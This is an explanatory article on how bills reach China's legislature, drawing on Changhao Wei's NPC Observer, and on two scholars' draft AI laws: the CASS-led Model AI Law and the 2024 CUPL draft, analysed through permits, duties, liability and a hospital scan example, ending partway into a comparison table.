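# Changhao Wei on the scholars' draft AI laws proposed in China

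## Changhao Wei and how a law reaches China's legislature

China has no general law on artificial intelligence, but two groups of Chinese legal scholars have each drafted one and published it in full. A team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, has issued its Model AI Law in numbered versions since August 2023. A second group, which includes Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), published its draft on 16 March 2024. Neither text is a government bill, though both are written as statutes and a reader abroad can easily mistake either for one. Changhao Wei has followed how texts become bills in China, and what happens to them afterwards, for ten years on his website, NPC Observer.

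Wei appears not to have written an article on either draft. He has reported on the official project for an AI law and explained the procedure any such law must go through, so any conclusion drawn from his work about the scholars' drafts is an inference, not his stated opinion.

China's legislature has two layers. The National People's Congress (NPC) has almost 3,000 delegates and meets in full once a year, usually in March. Its Standing Committee (NPCSC) has around 170 members, meets for a few days roughly every two months, and passes the vast majority of national laws. NPC Observer's *FAQs* call the full NPC a rubber stamp, which is fair, since it has never voted down anything on its agenda. The NPCSC is "less of a rubber stamp." One bill there failed to win a majority, and the committee shelved four others indefinitely.

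Wei writes in *About NPC Observer Monthly* that NPC Observer was founded in October 2016 to help English readers understand China's legislature. He added a newsletter in June 2023. He became a fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center in 2021. In May 2026, he told subscribers in *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Wei, 2026) that the fellowship would end in July and that he was working out what to do next. He intended to keep the site going, and it was still publishing previews of the legislature's sessions in August (NPC Observer, *NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026). It is unclear what post he has held since July.

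He works from the legislature's own plans, its annual work report, and its committees' reports on how they handled delegates' proposals. He reads them for what they commit somebody to do. Wei (2024), in *March 2024*, went through that year's NPCSC work report bill by bill and marked the ones already pending. He was confident that the two that had been reviewed twice would pass within the year, and less sure about the rest. He also expected an environmental code to reach the full NPC in 2026 or 2027, and the NPC passed it in March 2026. Wei (2025), in *May 2025*, even picked out one changed verb in a sentence about the foreign-related provisions of Chinese laws, but said he did not know whether the change meant anything.

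Wei has tracked a bill that the NPCSC reviewed in October 2020 but whose title it never disclosed. His best guess is that it is a property tax law.

### From proposal to vote

Only certain state bodies and groups of legislators can submit bills to China's legislature, and scholars, universities and companies are not among them. Under article 17 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)*, the full NPC takes bills from its Presidium (which runs each session), the NPCSC, the State Council (China's central government), the Central Military Commission, the National Supervisory Commission, the two highest judicial organs and the NPC's own special committees. Article 18 adds any delegation, or any 30 delegates acting together. The list for the NPCSC is nearly the same, except that the Council of Chairpersons, which leads the committee,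 replaces the Presidium, and a group bill needs ten committee members instead of 30 delegates.

Drafting comes before submission and can take years. Each project has a lead drafter, most often a State Council agency, a special committee or the Legislative Affairs Commission, which is the NPCSC's professional staff of more than 200. The NPCSC's current five-year plan, in the bilingual text from NPC Observer (2023), lists a submitting or drafting body for each of its 130 titled projects. The State Council is listed, alone or jointly, for 89 of them. The only listed body that is not a state organ is the official trade union federation.

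A ministry cannot send its draft straight to the legislature. The Ministry of Justice reviews and revises it, and the State Council must then approve it at a meeting under the premier. Bills can stall at this stage for a long time, even with the Party's backing and a published draft. The Communist Party's Central Committee called for a law to promote cultural industries in 2014, and the authorities released two drafts for public comment in 2019. According to NPC Observer's analysis of the five-year plan, the culture and justice ministries were still revising the text in October 2022. The following year, the NPCSC moved the project down a category, and the law had still not reached a first reading.

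Once a bill arrives, the Council of Chairpersons decides when it goes on the agenda. By default, a bill goes through three reviews, each at a separate session. At the first, a senior official from the drafting body usually explains the text, and members discuss it in small groups. Between sessions, the Legislative Affairs Commission and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee collect opinions, now normally including the public's, and write a new version. The second review typically comes four to ten months after the first, because the NPCSC's internal rules call for settling the major issues by then. A bill passes with a simple majority of all sitting members, and the president signs it into law but has no power to veto it.

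Bills take about ten months on average to go from first review to passage, according to NPC Observer, based on 51 bills that went through the three-review process between 2018 and 2023. A bill can pass after two reviews if there is broad consensus, or after one if it makes a narrow change or responds to an emergency. A contentious bill may need four or more. Before 2023, a bill lapsed if the legislature didn't take it up again within two years of a review. Since then, the leadership has been able to keep such a bill under consideration.

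The Communist Party's leadership has a say throughout. The NPCSC must ask it for instructions on major issues in lawmaking, and according to NPC Observer, the committee is unlikely to depart from them. The reviews can still change a bill. The 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations came out markedly milder than its earlier drafts, probably after heated argument in private.

### How the plans rank projects

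Since 1993 each NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC) has adopted a five-year legislative plan, which the Party's central leadership must approve. The plan sorts projects into tiers by how ready they are. Annual plans then schedule some of these projects, and the State Council issues its own annual plans. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported the release of both bodies' plans on 11 May. The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative work plan for the year, shows how the annual tiers differ from the five-year ones.

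| Plan | Tier | Meaning | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year, September 2023 | Category I | Conditions relatively ripe; submission planned before the term ends in 2028 | 79 projects |
| Five-year, September 2023 | Category II | Work to proceed without delay; submission when conditions ripen | 51 projects |
| Five-year, September 2023 | Category III | Conditions incomplete; more research needed | About a dozen topics |
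| Annual, 2026 | Continued review | Bills already before the legislature | 15 bills |
| Annual, 2026 | First review | Bills new to the legislature | 19 bills |
| Annual, 2026 | Backup projects | Preparation under way; review only if circumstances allow | 22 titled laws and several untitled areas |

A project in Category I of the five-year plan is much more likely to be reviewed by the NPCSC than one in Category II. By NPC Observer's count, the previous two legislatures completed on average about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects, where "completed" means that the NPCSC reviewed a bill, whether or not it passed.

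The site describes these plans as falling between binding orders and recommendations, but closer to orders. The legislature does not always follow them. In 2023 the site found that seven unfinished projects from the previous plan were missing from the new one, including a law on Antarctic activities and a revision of the law on urban real estate. Both are up for review in 2026, the first as a continued bill and the second as a new one. The site doubted at the time that the Antarctic law had been abandoned, because a committee had already finished a draft, though it guessed that the content might end up in the environmental code.

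The Category I list also ends with a paragraph that allows for unlisted bills in certain broad fields, including the "healthy development" of AI. NPC Observer read this as giving such bills priority but no guarantee that the NPCSC would consider any of them.

Wei defines a "backup project" in an annual plan as one that most likely will not come up for review that year. The 2026 plan's backup paragraph first lists titled laws, such as a telecommunications law and a revision of the law on lawyers. It then lists fields without titled laws, including online violence and, again, AI, in which the "relevant parties" are to proceed with research and drafting. A field is a weaker entry than a titled law because nobody has yet settled what the law would be called, or perhaps even whether there would be just one. A research project is weaker still, since the plan marks a topic for study without committing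 anyone to produce a bill. Category III consists of such topics, and the legislature may schedule one only after research has shown that the conditions are ripe.

### Bills from delegates

Every March, Chinese media report that delegates have "submitted a bill" on some pressing subject. Wei explained what follows in NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (February 2024). A delegate bill needs the backing of a delegation or at least 30 delegates, and it asks the legislature itself to act, nearly always by making or changing a law. A "suggestion" is a lesser proposal that a single delegate can file, usually with a government agency.

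Each year the session's secretariat screens the delegates' bills and advises the Presidium, in almost the same words, that none needs to go on the agenda. Organisers fix the agenda in advance and do not want surprises, and the bills are often unfit for a vote. Unlike government bills, they only "ideally" should include a draft text. In 2021, the last year with data, 51.8% did. The Presidium then refers the delegates' bills to the special committees. Over the next four to six months, each committee consults the relevant ministries, Party bodies and the bills' sponsors, and towards the end of the year it reports to the NPCSC with a recommendation.

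Wei (2024) wrote in *January 2024* that the NPC "hasn't directly acted on a delegate bill in decades". The explainer more carefully limits the claim to delegates' *legislative* bills over the last four decades. In 1993 the NPC did approve a bill from the Guangdong delegation, on preparations for the handover of Hong Kong, but that bill did not technically propose a law. A delegate bill came close in 2007, when the NPCSC amended the Civil Procedure Law mainly on the basis of one submitted that year, whose lead sponsor was the president of a provincial high court. Wei calls this a one-off and attributes its rarity to the shortage of well-drafted delegate bills.

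Delegates' influence is indirect. Wei relies on Xing Binwen, a law professor at Jilin University, who studied committee reports on 10,072 delegate bills from 1983 to 2015. Xing found that such bills can put a subject on the official plans, keep drafters working by requiring annual progress reports, and affect the content of government bills. They can also embarrass agencies into admitting that existing law is deficient. A 2021 bill on protecting black soil led a special committee to draft a law and submit it that same year. More often the effect is slow. Delegates asked for years for a household registration law. A committee conceded in 2002 that the existing rules, from the 1950s, were out of date, but the project did not get a formal place in a five-year plan until 2023, when it was listed in Category II.

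Wei sorts the committees' replies by how close each proposal is to becoming law. The closest are those the legislature has already passed or has under review. Next are projects already in a plan, which the committee urges the drafters to speed up, and proposals it thinks should enter one "when the conditions are ripe". Last are proposals the committee considers premature or unnecessary. In 2023, a bill asking for an AI law got the "ripe" answer, as did three on blood donation, even though the health ministry had already drafted a revision of the blood donation law. Three years later, that revision is only a backup project.

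Delegates are also submitting fewer bills. They averaged 465 a year from 2013 to 2022, and in March 2026 they filed 226, the fewest in at least two decades. Wei tentatively attributes the fall to stricter vetting before submission. The NPCSC now briefs delegates on what agencies are working on, and the delegations filter out some proposals early. Of the 222 legislative bills in 2026, 119 concerned projects already in the five-year plan. A bill on a planned subject may therefore reflect the plan more than any independent demand for the law.

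### Where a scholars' draft stands

A scholars' draft is not part of this procedure. It is not binding, no institution has to respond to it, and publishing it does not trigger any deadline. Its writers cannot submit it, and it does not become a backup or research project even if its subject is one.

The ideas in a scholars' draft can still reach the legislature if an authorised body takes them up. Thirty delegates could attach the text to a bill of their own. About half of such bills lack draft articles, which the text would supply. The bill would then go to a special committee like any other delegate bill. The ideas are probably more likely to enter the law through whoever drafts the official bill, since drafters repeatedly gather outside opinions and are free to borrow. In its 2026 plan, the NPC Standing Committee encourages this in general terms, calling for closer contact with the China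 Law Society, leading think tanks and research institutes, and for putting their findings to use. Whatever a ministry or committee borrows becomes its own proposal, and it can drop or rewrite the borrowed wording at any later stage.

Outsiders would have some chance of noticing if an official AI bill borrowed from the scholars' drafts. Xing could not measure how far delegate bills shape the government's texts, because the public cannot read those bills. The scholars' drafts are public, so anyone will be able to compare them with an official AI bill, article by article, once there is one.

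## The Model AI Law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

The older of the two scholars' drafts grew out of a CASS research project on how China reviews and regulates the ethics of AI. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's office for cyber and information law, chairs the project. His team released version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, the day China's interim rules on generative AI took effect. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, several of whom helped draft the model law.

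The Chinese text of version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's cyber and information law association, according to Yang's *让知产力绽放新质生产力|智能向善的新解法* (2025) in the newspaper *Legal Daily*. The English edition followed on 28 June. By then the project extended beyond CASS. The drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Version 3.0 lists 30 drafters.

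Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives the Chinese text in its *Translation* (2023), with an English version that the AI safety organisation Concordia AI arranged. The core of the draft remains in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, which both describe permits tied to a "negative list", registration, and duties for developers and providers. The drafters may have reworded or renumbered individual articles, so article numbers from version 1.0 may not match the later texts.

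### The negative list and the permit

Under Article 23, AI products and services on the negative list need a permit, and the rest need only registration, which the translation calls filing. The negative list does not ban products, and the draft has no list of prohibited applications, as Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The drafters justified the split partly on commercial grounds. One of them, Wang Jun, argued that consumers' distrust was limiting the industry's growth and that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

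The draft leaves the list to a national AI authority, which would publish it at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73) and update it periodically. Under Article 23, the authority must weigh how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much damage national security, the public interest, economic order or the rights of people and organisations would suffer if someone attacked the AI, tampered with it, destroyed it, or illegally obtained or used it. The second test does not mention harm from the AI's own errors, though a medical tool is more likely to hurt someone that way than through sabotage or misuse. The authority could still list such a tool because of its importance, but the article does not require it to.

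In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and Mingli Shi argued that the draft was too vague about what belongs on the list. Shi warned that a long or unclear list could hold back the technology that the drafters wanted to protect from overregulation. Shi overstates the problem a little in saying that the draft lacks criteria, since Article 23 gives some. But the article sets no threshold, and a company could not use it to predict whether it would need a permit. The summaries of versions 2.0 and 3.0 mention no threshold either, so the objection probably still holds.

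Article 24 requires a company to get the permit before it begins research and development. Applicants must be legal entities established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen (Article 25). A foreign company could therefore work on listed AI only through a Chinese entity headed by a Chinese citizen. Applicants also need specialist staff for safety and compliance, working systems for quality control, data security and ethics review, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funds.

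Article 26 also requires a safety assessment report and summaries of technical logs. A company that has not started developing a model would have neither for that model. The drafters seem to have written these requirements for finished products and then applied them to research.

The authority would check the papers within ten working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application, a deadline it could extend once by ten days. It would have to give written reasons for a refusal. Each permit would have a fixed term and scope, and the holder would have to apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the risk (Article 29). For a developer that updates its models every few months, reapplying could be a heavier burden than the first application. After a major safety incident, or repeated incidents or penalties, the authority could suspend the permit,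 and then revoke it if the problems continued (Article 28).

Registration is much lighter. Only providers must register, within 10 working days after launch (Article 44). They submit their contact details, the product's name, field of use and types of algorithm, and their own assessment of its safety. If the filing is complete, the authority has 30 working days to register the product and issue a number for the provider to display, and Article 45 gives it no grounds to refuse.

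### A single AI regulator

The authority would be a new National AI Office, responsible for both promoting and regulating AI (Article 12). It would set rules and standards, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations (Article 51). After an incident, it could summon a company, order it to fix the problem or hire an outside auditor, and suspend the activity (Article 54). It would also run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies have fewer duties, and publish a list of minor violations that carry no penalty.

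Shi explained the idea with a Chinese phrase about nine dragons governing the water, which describes several agencies claiming authority over the same subject and coordinating poorly as a result. China's data protection law was supposed to prevent this by having the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinate the work. Shi observed that the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others still share authority over data protection. Shi argued that an AI office would fare no better unless the law gave it concrete powers and limited those of existing agencies.

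The draft would let the office investigate and fine, but it does little to separate the office's role from that of other regulators. Under Article 12, other departments, including military ones, would keep acting within their own responsibilities. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, doubted that anyone could draw the boundary without first working out which AI harms existing laws cannot deal with. Version 2.0 added an expert committee on AI ethics, as Wang and colleagues describe, but its advice would not settle which regulator prevails in a dispute.

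### Developers and providers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI treat both companies that train models and companies that sell services built on them as service providers. The Model AI Law separates the first group, developers, from the second, providers, which Chen considered major progress. Most of the duties fall on providers. They must tell people when they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, explain decisions that greatly affect individuals' rights if a user asks, manage risks throughout the product's life, and audit their systems at least every two years. Developers must guard against bias in training data and design, manage risks during development, and help providers meet their duties.

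Chen thought that this duty to help would stop developers from citing contracts or business secrets to avoid it. The text is weaker, because Article 38 requires developers to share their risk records with providers only so far as trade secrets remain protected.

Both groups have to test AI for safety before release and keep records that let them trace the cause of an accident (Article 33). For AI on the negative list, both must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and carry out safety assessments. Providers of listed AI must make sure people can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs by itself (Article 50).

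Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, even if the models are not on the list. The draft does not define "foundation models", which Jason Zhou took in the usual sense of models trained on large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers must set rules for the companies that build on their models and stop serving those that seriously break the law. They may not abuse a dominant market position. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. Such supervision would be a real constraint on a large AI company, but the article does not specify who chooses the outsiders or whether they could stop any of the work they supervise.

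The definition of a developer in Article 71 is flawed. In the Chinese text, a developer is a person or organisation that engages *only* in research and development. Read literally, a company that both trains a model and sells it would be a provider but not a developer. Article 43 would then miss most of the companies it is presumably meant to cover. The English translation obscures this problem by moving the word "only". The drafters surely did not intend it, but an official drafter who borrowed the definition would have to fix it.

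### Fines and liability

For most violations, the office would first issue a warning, confiscate any illegal gains and order the company to correct the violation. It could also suspend the product. A company that refused to comply would face a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, Article 61 raises the maximum to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, without stating which applies. The 4% figure is larger for companies with revenue above 1.25 billion yuan. Managers and staff directly responsible could face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan. Working on listed AI without a permit carries a fine of up to 4% of revenue (Article 63).

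Some cross-references are wrong. Article 61 punishes breaches of Articles 34 to 51, a range that omits the duty to test AI before release (Article 33) and includes the office's own tasks (Article 51). The chapter on company duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50, so the drafters probably meant that range. Article 63 cites Article 32 for the permit requirement, which is in Article 24.

Article 69 matters more, because if an evaluation finds a company's compliance programme effective, the office would treat the company's violation as minor and waive the penalty. The article sets no limit on how serious the violation can be. If the violation is a crime, prosecutors could decide against arrest or prosecution on similar grounds. The large fines may therefore fall mostly on companies that have neglected compliance altogether.

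In civil claims, by contrast, a developer or provider must pay compensation under Article 66 if its AI damages someone's personal rights and interests and it has failed in its duties under the law, unless it can prove it was not at fault. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the company but does not impose strict liability, which would make it pay regardless of fault. If many people suffer harm, prosecutors and certain consumer organisations could sue in the public interest (Article 67).

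### A model sold to hospitals

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a large general-purpose model and sell it to hospitals to help doctors read scans. Under version 1.0, whether the company needs a permit would depend on the negative list. If the list included large general-purpose models, the company would need a permit before training. If it included only medical AI, the company could train the model freely but would need a permit before starting work on the hospital product. If it included neither, the company could develop and sell the product without a permit and register it up to ten working days after launch.

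During training, the company would have to manage risks and guard against bias. It would also need the outside supervisory body if a court or regulator overlooked the flaw in the definition of a developer. Before the sale, it would have to test the product and tell the hospitals what it was for and broadly how it worked. If the product were on the list, doctors would have to be able to override it at any time, which is easy when a doctor already reads every scan.

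Once the company learned of the missed tumour, it would have to fix the defect immediately. It would also have to report the case if a wrong reading counts as a "security incident" under Article 34. The translators note that the Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so a regulator could reasonably count a wrong reading as one. The company would then have to inform the hospitals and the authorities and find out whether the fault arose in development. If it did, other companies selling products based on the model would have to be warned, and the product would have to come off the market until the problem was solved.

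The draft would not require anyone to notify the patient, because the duty to notify and the right to an explanation extend only to "users", meaning whoever makes use of the AI, in this case the hospital or its doctors. The patient could still sue the company under Article 66. If the company had skipped its tests, it would have to pay unless it could prove that it was not at fault. If it had met every duty in the law and the model erred anyway, the patient would get nothing under Article 66. The article covers only developers and providers, so it would not apply to the hospital. The patient would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on medical negligence.

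The office could fine the company for its breaches, up to the higher maximum in a serious case. The company might avoid the fine if it had a good compliance programme, but it would still face the patient's claim.

### What changed after version 1.0

Version 1.0 had little on intellectual property, beyond requiring companies to respect it and the state to explore intellectual property systems suited to AI (Articles 10 and 14). Version 2.0 added provisions on training data, the protection of AI-generated output and how to identify infringement. The state-run Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) attributed the additions to the spread of AI through the economy, which had created demand for such rules. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the paper that clearer legal boundaries would make the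 law easier for companies to follow.

Wang and colleagues describe the same revision as a turn towards incentives for innovation. The revision introduced tax benefits for investment in AI safety, but also put specific duties on state bodies and platform operators. Version 3.0 also offers small and medium-sized companies tax incentives and a system of third-party evaluation, while adding protection for whistleblowers and rights for end users. Those rights might help the patient in the hospital case, depending on who counts as an end user.

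Chen's main complaint about version 1.0 was that it gave no separate treatment to open-source models, which their makers release for others to use and modify. The draft encouraged open-source platforms and communities (Article 16), but some of these models come from researchers who could not afford continuing compliance work. Version 2.0 proposed open-source communities and guidelines for companies, and version 3.0 added incentives. This is the clearest case of the drafters addressing a gap that a critic had identified, though incentives don't necessarily excuse a small developer from any duty. China's existing rules contain exemptions for open-source releases and research use, according to research led by Tongji University and reported in Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025).

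Copyright is a particular problem for open-source developers, who may have little money for licences. MLex reports in *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* that an updated scholars' proposal, apparently version 3.0, would clarify when fair use lets them train foundation models on protected works without the owner's permission. The proposal would also strengthen the "safe harbour" that shields providers of generative AI from liability if they meet certain conditions.

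Zhou and colleagues present the safe harbour as a way to balance innovation with accountability, especially where causes are uncertain or several parties share responsibility. The safe harbour's scope is unclear. MLex describes it as covering "infringement liability", probably a translation of *qinquan zeren*, which is also the general Chinese term for tort liability and the term Article 66 uses in version 1.0. The rule might cover only copyright and similar claims, or it might protect the company that sold the hospitals their model.

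The later versions do less to address Dorwart's concern about overlap with data protection law. He thought companies could fold some new duties, such as record-keeping and impact assessments, into what they already do. Others would be harder to combine. Data protection law divides responsibility between those who decide how to handle personal data and those who process it on their behalf, while the Model AI Law divides it between developers and providers. The company and the hospitals in the example would have to fit both schemes into one contract, and might face two sets of filings and security assessments.

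Version 2.0's provisions on personal information in research and development deal with the same subject, but they could just as easily add a third layer of rules. Version 3.0's approach is more promising because it requires an assessment of whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the technology and its risks. Such an assessment could show that two filing requirements duplicate each other, though someone would still have to repeal one of them.

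## The 2024 draft led from China University of Political Science and Law

Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and five colleagues, each from a different institution, wrote the second scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Zhang is a professor at CUPL in Beijing, and Yang is a professor at Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an. Four others teach at universities in Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and Wuhan, and Cheng Ying is a senior engineer at a government telecommunications research academy. The group launched the draft in Beijing on 16 March 2024, and an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law posted the text on WeChat. According to Global Times, all the drafters had taken part in lawmaking before. Zhang also sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, has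 contributed to consultations on China's AI rules.

Six of the seven explained their thinking that May in a journal symposium, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* ("AI law", 2024). The symposium also includes Zhou Hui's essay on version 2.0 of the Model AI Law, so it covers both groups' reasons.

The draft has 96 articles in nine chapters, which cover, in order, general principles, support for the industry, users' rights, the duties of developers and providers, supervision, special uses, international cooperation, legal liability and definitions. The chapter on supporting the industry is the longest. Zhang argued in the symposium that China leads the countries still catching up in AI, and that its law should therefore lighten companies' duties and allow for some mistakes.

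### What the law would cover

The law would apply to developing, providing and using AI in China, and to activity abroad that may affect the country's security, its public interest or the rights of people in China (Article 2). Article 95 would exempt personal and family use, scientific research, and free, open-source AI. Military AI would have separate rules.

Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, explained in the symposium that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments, and that people who release open models can't control what others do with them. Han meant the research exemption to end once a product reaches outsiders, but the text contains no such limit. Han also wanted to exempt only the act of *providing* free, open-source AI, whereas Article 95 exempts the AI itself. Under a literal reading, a hospital running a free model could also claim that the law did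 not apply to it. The draft makes no exception for very capable models, so a developer could avoid every duty in it by giving its model away as open source.

### Support for the industry and copyright

Chapter II covers computing power, algorithms and data. The state would plan computing centres and promote public platforms that smaller companies could use (Articles 15 and 16). If a centre's operator could no longer run it, a provincial department could put another in charge. Regulators would have industry bodies draw up a catalogue of recommended models (Article 17), and provinces would build pools of public data for AI (Article 21). Most of these articles set no funding amounts or deadlines, so their effect would depend on what governments later chose to fund.

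Article 24, which needs no budget, would let developers train models on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose or function, does not affect the data's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's rights. In the symposium, Cheng justified the article by saying that Chinese developers mostly train large models on foreign open-source datasets, because copyright keeps them from gathering commercial data and academic databases at home.

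The American centre that translated the draft concluded that it permits training on copyrighted material in most cases. That is probably the intention, but an illustrator could still argue that a model producing similar pictures harms their rights unreasonably. Developers must also mark their sources "in a conspicuous manner", and the article does not explain how to do so for a model trained on millions of works. Courts had given little guidance, and *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) found no reported Chinese case on training with unlicensed material.

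Article 36 would protect works and inventions that people make with AI if they meet the usual tests of copyright or patent law. Protection would depend on how much the user contributed. The owner would have to be a person or a legal entity, and the user would have to disclose when AI produced most of the content. The rights would go to the user unless the user and the provider agreed otherwise. Similarly, in a 2023 case that McLellan and colleagues describe, a Beijing court gave copyright in an AI-generated picture to the user, who had written tens of lines of prompts and adjusted the image several times.

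### Rights and general duties

Users would have the right to know what a product does, where it may fail and how to complain (Article 33), and could generally refuse or stop using AI (Article 35). Article 35 would also let anyone whose rights AI may significantly affect, including people who don't use the system, ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision that AI made alone, and have a human take part in a new one. Employers could not dismiss or punish workers solely on the basis of AI (Article 37). If a provider refused or delayed a request, the person could sue (Article 40).

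Developers and providers of all AI must assess its risks before release, including bias and effects on people's rights, and repeat the assessment after significant changes (Article 42). They may carry out the assessment themselves, but must keep the report for three years. They must also keep logs, look for vulnerabilities and report major incidents (Articles 41 and 43). Article 41 lets them weigh the cost of a safeguard against the size and likelihood of the risk. Providers must label content, stop illegal output and act against users who break the law (Articles 46 to 48).

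### Critical AI

Heavier duties apply to "critical AI". Article 50 lists four kinds:

- AI in critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems on which the country depends
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use
- other AI that laws or administrative regulations specify.

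The article gives no figures for foundation models. Article 62 leaves it to "the State" to identify critical AI and announce the results, without naming a ministry. Several ministries could each have a claim to decide whether a general-purpose model is critical.

A provider would have to register on a national platform within seven working days of receiving notice of its designation, and the regulator would have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material (Article 53). Developers and providers would need a dedicated security team and a named person in charge (Article 52). They would have to assess risks at least once a year and report the results, disclose the risks they discover to users, and give users a way to supervise the system (Articles 54 and 55). They would also need an emergency plan and could shut the system down if necessary (Article 56). Regulators would run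 spot checks and drills and could hire outside auditors.

Article 51 requires developers to plan and build security measures alongside critical AI, but a developer may not learn that its model is critical until after launch.

The draft's duties to assess risks, label content and report major incidents apply to ordinary AI as well as critical AI. Cheng told Global Times that the draft regulates only critical AI, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans some uses. That overstates the contrast, though the draft does lack a list of banned uses.

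### Supervision, special uses and general-purpose AI

Existing government departments would each regulate AI in their own fields (Article 59), and a new mechanism would coordinate them (Article 58). The departments could inspect premises, copy records and seize equipment (Article 65). They would also run trials in which companies get relief from some requirements or liability (Article 66) and set up an expert committee for advice (Article 68).

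Chapter VI deals with nine special subjects, mostly in a few sentences each. Government bodies, courts and doctors may use AI's decisions only as a reference (Articles 69, 70 and 72). Organisations must prefer other methods to biometric recognition if those methods would do the same job (Article 74). Social credit scoring is allowed if it does not infringe rights such as equal access to public services (Article 76). The chapter is deliberately brief, as Cheng wrote in the symposium that the law should set broad rules and leave details such as liability for medical AI to separate laws.

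The ninth subject is general-purpose AI, which Article 94 defines as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in many fields. The Chinese term can also mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the translation uses both terms. Under Article 77, developers must make such systems safe and trustworthy through technical means such as "value alignment", or techniques for keeping a system's behaviour in line with human values. They must regularly assess safety in light of the system's risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator.

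This duty would apply to today's large language models on any ordinary reading. But Article 77 sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and it gives the regulator no specific power to halt development. A company that kept its most capable model in-house might also argue that it was doing exempt research.

### Liability, insurance and fines

A provider of ordinary AI must pay for damage if it failed in its duties under the law. A provider of critical AI must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault (Article 85). Users pay if they are at fault, and developers and providers are also liable if they breached their duties (Article 86). If a product is defective, the injured person can claim against its producer and seller (Article 88). Punitive damages are available in serious cases where someone knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing (Article 89).

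When one company builds on another's foundation model, the company or user at the later stage is normally responsible for violations. The foundation model's provider shares liability if it knew or should have known about illegal activity and failed to act, unless the model is open source (Article 90). Similarly, a provider that receives a complaint with evidence that its users are infringing others' rights must act promptly or share liability for any further damage (Article 87).

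Insurance would be voluntary. The state would encourage companies to buy it and insurers to develop it (Article 26). Injured people could claim directly from the insurer, and the wrongdoer would pay any shortfall (Article 91). An insurer could inspect the company's safety measures, and raise the premium or cancel the policy if the company neglected them (Article 44). In the translation, companies keep "policyholders" safe, but Yang Jianjun's symposium summary uses the Chinese term for the thing insured, here the AI product, which makes more sense.

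Serious violations carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, slightly above the 4% in the Model AI Law's first version. Managers could face fines of up to 1 million yuan and a temporary ban from senior posts (Article 82). Regulators may reduce or waive penalties for a company with an effective compliance system, but unlike under the Model AI Law's waiver, the company must also cooperate, correct the violation and accept punishment (Article 93).

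### The same model, sold to hospitals

Under this draft, the company that trains a general-purpose model and sells it to hospitals to help read scans would not need a permit, though it would still need any approval required by other laws (Article 49). It could train on medical textbooks without paying if it met the conditions of Article 24. Using patients' scans would be more difficult, because analysing someone's health information with AI requires consent or another legal basis (Article 34). The company would be both a developer and a provider. The draft's definitions do not contain the stray "only" that causes problems in the Model AI Law's definition of a developer.

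Before the sale, the company would have to assess the risks and tell the hospitals about the model's limits. The model would very probably meet the test for critical AI, since a wrong reading can kill a patient, and it might also qualify because of its size. But the annual assessments and other extra duties might start only when a regulator notifies the company, which is how Wang and colleagues read the draft.

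Suppose the model then misses a tumour and the doctor accepts its reading. If the model was critical AI, the patient could sue the company without identifying a duty it had broken, and the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. If it was not critical AI, the patient would have to show a breach, such as a missing risk assessment. If the regulator had never designated the model, a court would have to decide whether meeting the criteria in Article 50 was enough to make it critical AI.

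The patient could also sue the hospital, which counts as a user. Doctors are allowed to use AI's output only as a reference, so a doctor who relied on it entirely would probably be at fault. The patient could bring a claim for a defective product too, though a company that supplies the model over the internet might argue that it sells a service rather than a product.

The company would have to report a major incident to the regulator and warn the hospitals of the risk. As in the Model AI Law, nobody has to tell the patient. But a patient who found out could demand an explanation from the company under Article 35. The first version of the Model AI Law gives that right only to users.

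### The two drafts compared

| Point | Model AI Law | CUPL draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission before release | Permit for AI on the negative list | No new permit; registration after designation as critical AI |
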